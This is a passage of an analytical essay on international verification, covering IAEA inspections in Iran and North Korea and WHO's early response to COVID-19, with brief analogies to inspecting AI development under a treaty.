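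Before the war, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the strikes ended two days later. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attacks ended the inspections, and Iran then prevented them from resuming at the damaged sites.

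### The uranium nobody can account for

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile is for the day the bombing began. It includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from information that Iran had supplied and from the plants' operating records. In significant quantities, the stock comes to:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

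265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The verified part alone comes to 10.4 bombs' worth, so the estimated 8 kg makes little difference. "Ten bombs" is a fair shorthand for the amount of material, but Iran would still have to enrich the uranium further, turn it into metal and have a working weapon design. The Business Times adds that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown.

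Before the war, Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA asked to check the uranium in the tunnels, and Iran replied the same day that the complex had come under illegal attack. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of uranium remains at one site, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that both the agency and Western powers think most of the 60% stock is intact. These beliefs are reasonable, but satellite images of a tunnel entrance cannot show how much uranium is inside.

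Regaining access would not by itself let inspectors account for all the enriched uranium. If they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb. It might be buried under rubble, it might have escaped as gas when a bomb hit, or someone might have moved it to a site the agency doesn't know about. Inspectors would have to rule out the last possibility, and every month without access makes that harder. At the end of July 2025, the agency had already reminded Iran that verification of the uranium was overdue under the agency's one-month goal.

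### The Cairo agreement

Grossi tried to negotiate renewed access for inspectors. On 9 September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran was to report on the state of the damaged facilities and the material in them, as its safeguards agreement already required. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities.

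The Cairo agreement failed at the damaged sites, mainly because of a separate dispute over sanctions. The 2015 deal had a "snapback" clause, which let a participant bring back the old UN sanctions by accusing Iran of serious violations. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the European powers used the clause because Iran had not resumed full cooperation with the IAEA, clarified the state of its uranium or entered direct talks with the United States. The sanctions came back on 28 September. Iran called their return legally void, a view Russia and China share, and stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement.

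On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium and the bombed sites. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. It had responded similarly in 2006, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the first referral. A vote is almost the Board's only way to put pressure on Iran, and Iran can respond by reducing access. But if the Board never voted, Iran would have less reason to grant access.

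### A second war, and where inspectors could still go

In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. Technical discussions were to follow in Vienna in the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency once more stopped its inspections.

Grossi confirmed in his June report that the attackers had again hit the sites of some nuclear facilities, although the agency had to rely on satellite images and what Iran told it. The images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and severe damage to the heavy-water production plant at Khondab, near Arak. The agency does not class the Khondab plant as a nuclear facility because it contains no nuclear material. In March and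 April, Iran notified the agency four times of attacks on the Bushehr site.

Accounts differ on where inspectors have been since the first war. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that IAEA staff had visited Iran only once since the June 2025 strikes. The agency's own reports show considerably more visits, at least until the second war:

| Period | Where inspectors got in | Where they did not |
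|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material | The eight facilities damaged in June 2025, and the new Isfahan enrichment plant |
| 28 February to early June 2026 | Bushehr, on 1–3 June | Everywhere else |
| Early June to early September 2026 | Nowhere | All declared facilities |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr, in September and October | Everywhere else |

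The summer entry comes from the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The October visit to Bushehr appears in the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the agency's November report.

Tabnak's text also reports that on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium. One option was for Iran to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. On 8 July Trump announced that the memorandum was over, a decision in which the agency had no say.

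### Fifteen months from finding to referral

The Board owed the Security Council a report on its June 2025 finding but was slow to send it. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech in which the Western sponsors introduced the September resolution, lists the delays. The Board put off the report in June, September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran another chance. Its votes went as follows:

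| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on the uranium and the bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Regretted Iran's continued failure to comply and warned of further action | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

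JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) and Murphy report that Niger voted against the resolutions with Russia and China in both November and September. The Board's membership did not change between June and September 2026, so the rise from 21 to 23 votes in favour suggests that Iran's refusal to let inspectors in over the summer persuaded two governments to stop abstaining.

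The delay was political, since the Board held back a report that it owed the Council. But it worked in Iran's favour, the sponsors gave their reasons openly, and nobody altered the inspectors' findings in the meantime, so it was less serious than suppressing a finding. Still, it shows that the Board can postpone even a mandatory step for as long as it finds the delay useful.

The second referral could also lead to less than the first, because snapback had restored the six old resolutions a year earlier. Any new penalties would face the Russian and Chinese vetoes, so Murphy judged concrete action unlikely. Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October and urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). According to Tabnak's text, he also suggested returning to the Cairo agreement to settle the practical problems.

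On 13 November, Grossi told the Board that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes him asking Iran for "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. On 15 November, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged facilities until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

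In its yearly report for 2025, the agency declined to draw a conclusion about the Iranian material it could not check, including the highly enriched uranium. That it could not rule out diversion does not mean that Iran diverted something, but the lack of evidence of diversion is not very reassuring when nobody can check. The staff did competent work in keeping a good count up to 13 June 2025 and not extending it to the months that followed.

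### The dispute over the agency's impartiality

Iran blames the attacks for the inspectors' loss of access. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued at the Board in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after the September vote he called the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

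The timing of the attacks is weak evidence that inspectors helped anyone choose targets, though it makes the accusation understandable. Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and the second war began the day after Grossi's February report, which described the vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels. But Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and a twelve-day air campaign takes more than a day to plan. The February report was also routine, since the Board had requested one before each quarterly meeting. A government can use a finding to justify an attack it was already planning, and inspectors cannot prevent this.

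Iran has a better argument about the future. To account for its surviving uranium, it would have to tell the agency where the uranium is, and a leak would give attackers a list of targets. Trump has continued to threaten Iran's nuclear facilities in public, and Iran complained to the agency about this on 3 November. Grossi replies that Iran cannot legally make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. He is probably right about the law, but that is unlikely to reassure a government whose nuclear sites have been bombed twice.

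Iran's conduct weakens its claim that inspection is impossible under threat. It reported repeated attacks on the Bushehr site in the spring of 2026 and still admitted inspectors there in June. Over the following months it kept them out of the Tehran research reactor, which the June 2025 strikes had not damaged, so danger alone doesn't explain which sites it opened. Bushehr is also the easiest site to open, because it is a power station with low-enriched fuel and inspectors can learn nothing there about the missing stock.

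Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports from the Board's 19 November meeting that Western governments reply that no current technical or safety reason keeps inspectors away and that Iran is "stonewalling". Their September statement conceded only that safety concerns had "impacted" verification, which is oddly mild wording given that the United States was describing the effect of its own bombs. Russia took Iran's side on procedure. In a November statement, the Russian Federation (2025) pointed out that neither Grossi nor his report had asked the Board for a resolution. This was a fair point about the report, but the Board can act without the Director General's invitation. China voted with Russia.

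The charge of bias fits the Board better than it fits the staff. On the first day of the bombing, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack peaceful nuclear facilities, and reminded it of General Conference resolutions under which any such armed attack violates international law and the agency's Statute. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. In its resolution of June 2026, the Board deeply regretted Iran's failure to give access but did not mention the bombing that drove the inspectors out. One of the states that proposed the September referral had taken part in that bombing.

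Member states can also damage trust in inspectors without interfering with their findings. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer appalling and argued that it could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi was still trying to persuade Iran to let inspectors back in, and he then had to write to Iran that they would make efforts to protect confidential information.

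## Why could inspectors not stop North Korea?

North Korea is the only state that has come under comprehensive safeguards, announced that it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty, and then tested nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992 and found within months that the country's first declaration was wrong. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test fourteen years later. Inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009.

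### The samples that did not match

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May it gave the IAEA its initial report, which listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby. It declared about 90 g, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

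Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. Reprocessing splits a batch of spent fuel into these two streams, so the traces of plutonium left in the waste should have the same mix of isotopes as the separated plutonium. The mix also shows roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor, because heavier isotopes build up over time.

By July 1992 the IAEA's analyses contradicted North Korea's declaration. The plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel, nor did it match the waste, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Hans Blix, who headed the agency, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. The mismatch meant that there had to be undeclared waste from producing the declared plutonium, as well as undeclared plutonium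 from the process that left the declared waste. The analyses also pointed to several rounds of reprocessing.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. Blix told the Council that it might be grams or kilograms. To narrow this down, inspectors needed to find the rest of the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix estimated that there would be about 200 cubic metres of waste for each kilogram of plutonium, so one significant quantity (8 kilograms) would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, more than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

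Satellite pictures from an outside party the agency did not name showed two places at Yongbyon where the waste might be. One was a building that IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. They had seen a single storey containing military equipment, but pictures taken during construction showed another storey below, which landscaping now hid. The other looked like the waste store at Iraq's Tuwaitha centre. Someone had recently covered it with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

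Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea within about two months, using material the government had presented to them. This was a technical success, especially after what they had missed in Iraq. Blix credited it partly to better techniques and partly to the extra information the agency was receiving. North Korea objected to the use of outside information, but the agency's own samples had already raised the doubts.

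### The refused inspection

Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit to the two sites. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first the agency had demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea answered that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. The Board looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session. On 25 February it called for access without taking a vote and asked Blix to report back within a month.

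North Korea refused Blix's request on 10 March, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, less than eight weeks after the request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. After its June 2025 finding against Iran, the Board took fifteen months to refer that case. The Board based its finding against North Korea on the refusal of access and the agency's inability to rule out diversion. It did not claim that North Korea had diverted plutonium to a bomb.

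Blix had warned the Council that inspectors needed its backing when a state resisted. On 11 May the Council adopted a resolution by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving and to comply with its safeguards agreement, but imposed no penalty. North Korea opened talks with the United States instead, and on 11 June suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect.

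### The freeze

The dispute got worse in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the small reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of how it had used the fuel. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze five nuclear facilities. In return, the United States would arrange for the supply of two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and would provide fuel oil in the meantime.

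Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor the freeze, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). Their job was narrower than it would have been under ordinary safeguards. They could confirm that the five facilities were not running, but the deal postponed full inspection until the first new reactor was well under way, so the question from 1992 remained open.

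In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The fuel deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

### Leaving the treaty

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events and give three months' notice to all other members and to the Security Council. The treaty gives no one the power to reject the explanation.

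North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of its withdrawal notice in 1993. Its legal status was already in dispute then. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, the Western view was that North Korea was still a member because it had suspended its withdrawal, while North Korea held that it had left and had suspended only the effect of its withdrawal to allow talks. The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice, so critics of the 2003 announcement held that North Korea had to start again, giving every member a full three months' notice and a proper explanation.

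Giving full notice would have delayed the exit only until April 2003. A more serious objection is that a state already in breach should not be able to escape its obligations by leaving. Such a state remains responsible for what it did as a member, but that gives inspectors no practical way to return.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea left it. The Security Council has demanded that North Korea "return" to the treaty, which suggests that it left. Yet the IAEA still calls on it to carry out its safeguards agreement, which lasts only while North Korea is a member. Governments have some reason to leave the question open. If they accepted the exit, they would weaken their case that North Korea is breaking the treaty. If they rejected it, they would have to count a nuclear-armed North Korea among the members that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

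The withdrawal clause weakens inspection even when a state uses it properly. A member can legally build reactors and enrichment plants under inspection, then leave the treaty and keep them. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium in spent fuel into bomb parts takes one to three months, so the parts could be ready before the three-month notice period ends. An AI agreement with a similar clause would have the same gap, because a state could train a powerful system under inspection, give notice and keep the weights.

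### The tests, and the end of the UN panel

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme, thirteen years after the IAEA had referred the case to it. Talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia brought inspectors back to Yongbyon in July 2007 to check that facilities stayed shut. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested another device the next month. It tested again in 2013, 2016 and 2017, and Russia and China voted for the sanctions that followed each test.

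From 2009 a UN panel of experts, including Russian and Chinese members, monitored these sanctions and reported who was breaking them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The panel disbanded in April.

Russia could do this with a single vote because the panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council extended it. The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force with no panel to monitor them. (Under the snapback clause in the Iran deal, by contrast, a veto could only help to bring sanctions back.) Russia argued that the sanctions had outlived their purpose and wanted a time limit on them. But the panel was also investigating reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia. This was a plain case of great-power obstruction,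 since a permanent member shut down a body that was investigating that member's conduct.

In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and Britain, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on the members' own information and on public sources. The team notified 35 countries before publishing and included substantive replies. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify every media report it cites.

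The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in breach of the sanctions, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The estimate of workers is rough at best, since the upper figure is almost three times the lower one. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

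The report may well be right, but China and Russia can dismiss the team as a club of American allies more easily than they could the UN panel. Neither country takes part in the team, and all its members oppose North Korea's programme. The members seem to recognise this problem, because in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* they ask the Security Council to bring back the old panel.

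### What the IAEA can see from outside

Without inspectors in the country, the IAEA relies mainly on satellite images and published material. Its staff can often tell whether a reactor is running by checking for cooling water flowing out of it. In December 2023, steam and melting ice in the river showed that a new reactor at Yongbyon was discharging warm water.

Enrichment plants are harder to monitor, because centrifuges sit indoors and give off little that a satellite can detect. The agency watched a new building go up at Yongbyon from December 2024 and noticed that it resembled known enrichment plants. On 3 June 2026, state media published a photograph of Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, walking between rows of centrifuges at an undisclosed location. Five days later, Grossi told the Board that the interior in the photograph was consistent with the agency's observations of the Yongbyon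 building (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). By the end of August, the agency had identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*, 2026).

This was good detective work, but it depended on Kim wanting people to see the centrifuges. Estimating how much uranium the plant can make also requires several assumptions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* estimates that the plant at Kangson, near the capital, probably has 3,936 centrifuges in 24 cascades and can make about 70 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. If the new plant has the same kind of cascades and machines, 28 cascades would make about 82 kg a year, enough for roughly three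 bombs. State media suggest that the new machines are better, and if so, this figure is too low.

Grossi told the Board on 18 November that North Korea had started another extension to the older Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). In April he had estimated the arsenal at a few dozen warheads (Cyprus Mail, *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*, 2026), while Davenport cites an outside estimate of about 60. In Iran, the IAEA could give the stock of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram on the day the bombing began. From outside North Korea, it can tell that buildings exist and that some appear to be operating, but it cannot measure what they produce.

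### Did inspection fail, or enforcement?

Inspections did not prevent North Korea from building a bomb, but the IAEA aims only to detect diversion early enough for governments to act. By that standard the plutonium case went well, because governments had more than thirteen years between the agency's warning and the first test.

Detection worked much less well for uranium. The IAEA had not found North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon by 2010, when American scientists saw it during a visit at North Korea's invitation. The agency had a fair excuse, since its inspectors had been confined to five facilities during the freeze and were out of the country by 2010. Still, the claim that detection worked and enforcement was missing fits 1993 better than it fits the programme as a whole.

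Governments had ways to punish North Korea but judged the likely consequences too severe. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul, and China opposed sanctions. Better sampling by inspectors would not have changed that judgement much. Governments offered incentives for a freeze instead, and the value of that freeze depends on what North Korea would have built without it.

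A rough calculation gives some idea. The small reactor produces about 25 MW of heat, and reactors of its type make about 0.9 g of plutonium for each megawatt-day:

25 MW × 300 days × 0.9 g ≈ 6.8 kg of plutonium a year

Over eight years of fairly steady running, that comes to about 54 kg, or nearly seven significant quantities. North Korea was also building two larger reactors, with ten and forty times the small one's electrical capacity. On the same assumptions, they could together have made more than 300 kg a year, enough for about forty bombs. North Korea might never have finished them or run them well, but it stopped building both under the 1994 deal and, according to the IAEA's 2024 report, has not resumed work on either. The largest benefit of the freeze has therefore outlasted the deal by more than two decades.

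North Korea kept the spent fuel it had unloaded in 1994 under the freeze, and after expelling the inspectors it reprocessed that fuel for plutonium. It had also found another route to a bomb. The James Martin Center cites customs data showing that North Korea imported centrifuge components in the early 2000s, and inspectors watching five idle buildings at Yongbyon had little chance of noticing these imports.

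## How well did WHO handle COVID-19?

IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter the nuclear plants that a state has declared, although Iran and North Korea have kept them out for long periods. WHO's staff have no such right anywhere. In an epidemic, they collect reports from governments, doctors and journalists, judge how dangerous the disease is, and warn other countries, usually before the evidence is complete. WHO's hardest test was COVID-19, which doctors in Wuhan, China, first noticed in December 2019 as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

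### What states must report, and who raises the alarm

Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, a state's health officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours. They ask whether it has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of the four answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours and then keep sending the detailed information it has.

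Governments also have a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, because an honest report can lead to travel and trade restrictions that reduce tourism and exports. The Regulations forbid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but nobody can punish a country that closes its border anyway.

If WHO staff see a worrying news report, they can ask the state to verify it without waiting for a notification, and the state must give a first answer within 24 hours. They can also offer to send experts, but the state may decline, because the governments that wrote the Regulations kept control over who enters their territory. WHO may then tell other countries what it has learned from other sources, but it can do little more.

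The Director-General can declare a PHEIC, WHO's formal alarm, when an extraordinary event endangers other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. He normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts first. The affected state may present its views to the committee, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by that state. The committee only advises, and in July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General since 2017, declared an emergency over mpox although most of its members were against it.

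### From Wuhan to a pandemic

In May 2020 WHO's members asked for an outside review of the response to COVID-19. Tedros chose two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, to lead the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which carried out the review. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), includes a chronology based on interviews and WHO's internal documents.

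WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 by three routes, none of which was a notification from China's government. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO. WHO's monitoring system picked up a machine translation of a Chinese news article on ProMED, a website for disease alerts. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission.

| Date | What happened |
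|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia |
| 1–3 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information, then for formal verification; Chinese officials brief it on 44 cases |
| 2 January | Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology decode the virus's genome but do not publish it |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome |
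| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people; WHO's first mission reaches Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee splits, and Tedros does not declare a PHEIC; China locks down Wuhan after 830 cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | Tedros declares a PHEIC, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
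| 16–24 February | A joint team of WHO and Chinese experts studies the outbreak in China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO alerted every government only five days after the first signal of the outbreak. It was more hesitant to say how serious the outbreak might be. On 14 January it posted on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, though one of its experts told reporters the same day that limited transmission was possible.

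The Independent Panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. WHO's usual practice was to advise on the balance of existing evidence, but evidence about a new respiratory virus tends to arrive after people are infected, so this practice delays warnings. Rules for raising an alarm about AI would also need a default assumption, and assuming there is no danger until the evidence is clear would cause the same delay.

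### Eight days in January and the whole of February

The Panel's best-known finding about WHO is that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. That seems right, because the virus was new and by then people had died, travellers had carried it to Thailand and Japan, and Chinese experts had confirmed that people were infecting each other. Tedros could have declared a PHEIC even though the committee was split, as he later did for mpox.

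How much did the eight days matter? Chinese data that the Associated Press cited suggest that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. That is 28 days, so the number of cases doubled about every four days:

28 days ÷ log₂(100) ≈ 4.2 days

28 days ÷ log₂(200) ≈ 3.7 days

Eight days is therefore about two doublings, or a fourfold increase. Another 41 days passed between 30 January and 11 March, when WHO used the word "pandemic", which is enough time for ten doublings at the same pace. The comparison is rough, because the lockdown in Wuhan slowed the virus there and an alarm helps only if governments respond to it. Even so, most of the lost time came after the alarm on 30 January.

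The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Most governments waited to act until they had many cases at home or their hospitals were filling up. The Panel thought they waited partly because they didn't understand the threat, and partly because waiting looked cheaper than closing things down for a disease that might turn out to be mild. South Korea, Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand and New Zealand received the same WHO notices and tried to contain the virus aggressively, so the notices contained enough information for a government that was inclined to act. Governments in the countries that SARS had hit hardest in 2003 had built command structures for the next outbreak.

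The terminology also caused trouble. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) was the strongest alarm the Regulations provided, but many people didn't know that and kept asking when WHO would declare a pandemic, a term the Regulations did not then define. Some governments acted in earnest only in response to WHO calling COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, though the term had no legal force.

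Scores for countries' readiness also failed to predict which countries would do well. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an independent academic ranking, and WHO's members had rated their own core capacities at an average of 64 out of 100. According to the Panel, the scores were poor predictors because they did not account for leadership and trust in government.

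There are some reasons to be cautious about the Panel's independence. Tedros picked its leaders, and one of its thirteen members, Zhong Nanshan, was the Chinese doctor who had announced on television that the virus spread between people. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* points out that the Panel mostly blamed member states in general and avoided singling out any country, including China. Still, the Panel criticised WHO, which had set it up, on the central question of timing.

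### Praise in public, complaints in private

Throughout January 2020, WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words". WHO officials described China's conduct very differently in internal meetings that month, according to recordings the Associated Press obtained. The Los Angeles Times published the AP's investigation as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*.

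China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The government laboratories released their sequences on 12 January, only after the Shanghai team had published its own. China held back detailed data on patients for at least two more weeks. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained in one meeting that officials gave his office information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, wanted to "shift gears" and press harder. When Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, he thanked China warmly and did not mention the delays or his staff's concerns.

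WHO's officials flattered China because they could not compel it to share anything, needed an invitation to enter, and worried about getting Chinese scientists into trouble. After Tedros visited Beijing in late January, China let the joint mission in. The mission's report covered 55,924 confirmed cases and gave other countries much of what they first knew about who was falling seriously ill. If flattery got the mission in a week or two sooner, it may have saved lives.

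Nobody can show that WHO's praise won China's cooperation. China had its own reasons to admit foreign experts by February, when it wanted to demonstrate that the lockdown was working, and weeks of praise in January had not produced the patient data. Health ministers elsewhere had to decide how far to trust China's figures. If WHO told them that China was sharing everything immediately, they had reason to think that "no clear evidence" of human transmission meant that someone had looked thoroughly and shown WHO the results. The recordings contain no sign that WHO's staff changed their assessment of the virus to please China, but the staff did misdescribe the quality of their information. This was a mild case of politicization, because it served China's interest and other governments needed to know how good the information was.

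The praise also lost WHO some trust. President Trump accused it of colluding with China and announced at the end of May 2020 that he was cutting ties with it. The recordings weaken the charge of collusion, since they show that WHO officials were themselves short of information. They also show that WHO's public thanks were misleading, which is a serious problem for an agency that can do little except issue warnings and needs people to believe them.

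WHO could have been polite without being untruthful. The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran listed what inspectors had asked for and not received, in dry language and on a fixed schedule. Because its Board requires those reports, the IAEA's head doesn't have to decide each time whether to embarrass a government. A rule requiring WHO to publish any request left unanswered after, say, three days would have spared Tedros a similar decision.

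### SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014

WHO had been blunter with China over SARS. That disease, also caused by a new coronavirus, began in southern China in late 2002, and the government played it down for months. In March 2003 WHO issued a global alert and then advised travellers to avoid affected areas, although its regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General and a former prime minister of Norway, said publicly that China should have been more open. In April China dismissed its health minister and began reporting many more cases. The outbreak ended that summer after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

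The SARS episode counts against the idea that WHO must flatter a powerful state to get anything from it, but it doesn't prove that bluntness would have worked in 2020. A Chinese military doctor had also exposed the concealment of SARS cases, and SARS was easier to stop than COVID-19. People with SARS were most infectious when they were most ill, so isolating the sick was effective, whereas people can spread COVID-19 before they feel unwell. Oddly, governments responded to Brundtland's success by setting conditions for the next emergency. The Independent Panel notes that the 2005 Regulations imposed requirements that a Director-General had to meet before acting.

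WHO was much slower with Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and within days Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, was calling its spread unprecedented. WHO publicly disagreed. It declared a PHEIC only on 8 August, 138 days after Guinea's report, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior officials had discussed an emergency in June but worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The outbreak killed over 11,000 people. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone are among the world's poorest states, so fear of a great power can't explain WHO's deference in 2014.

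### The mistake about the air

On 28 March 2020, WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets that fell to the ground soon after someone coughed or spoke, so it advised people to wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart. But infected people also breathe out much finer particles, which can float across a room and build up when ventilation is poor.

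Part of the trouble was an old classification. WHO's guidance treated particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that travel no more than about a metre. But the speed at which such a small drop falls depends on the square of its diameter. In still air, a drop of 100 micrometres falls 1.5 metres in about five seconds. A drop of 5 micrometres has a twentieth of the diameter, so it takes about 400 times as long:

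5 seconds × 20² = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

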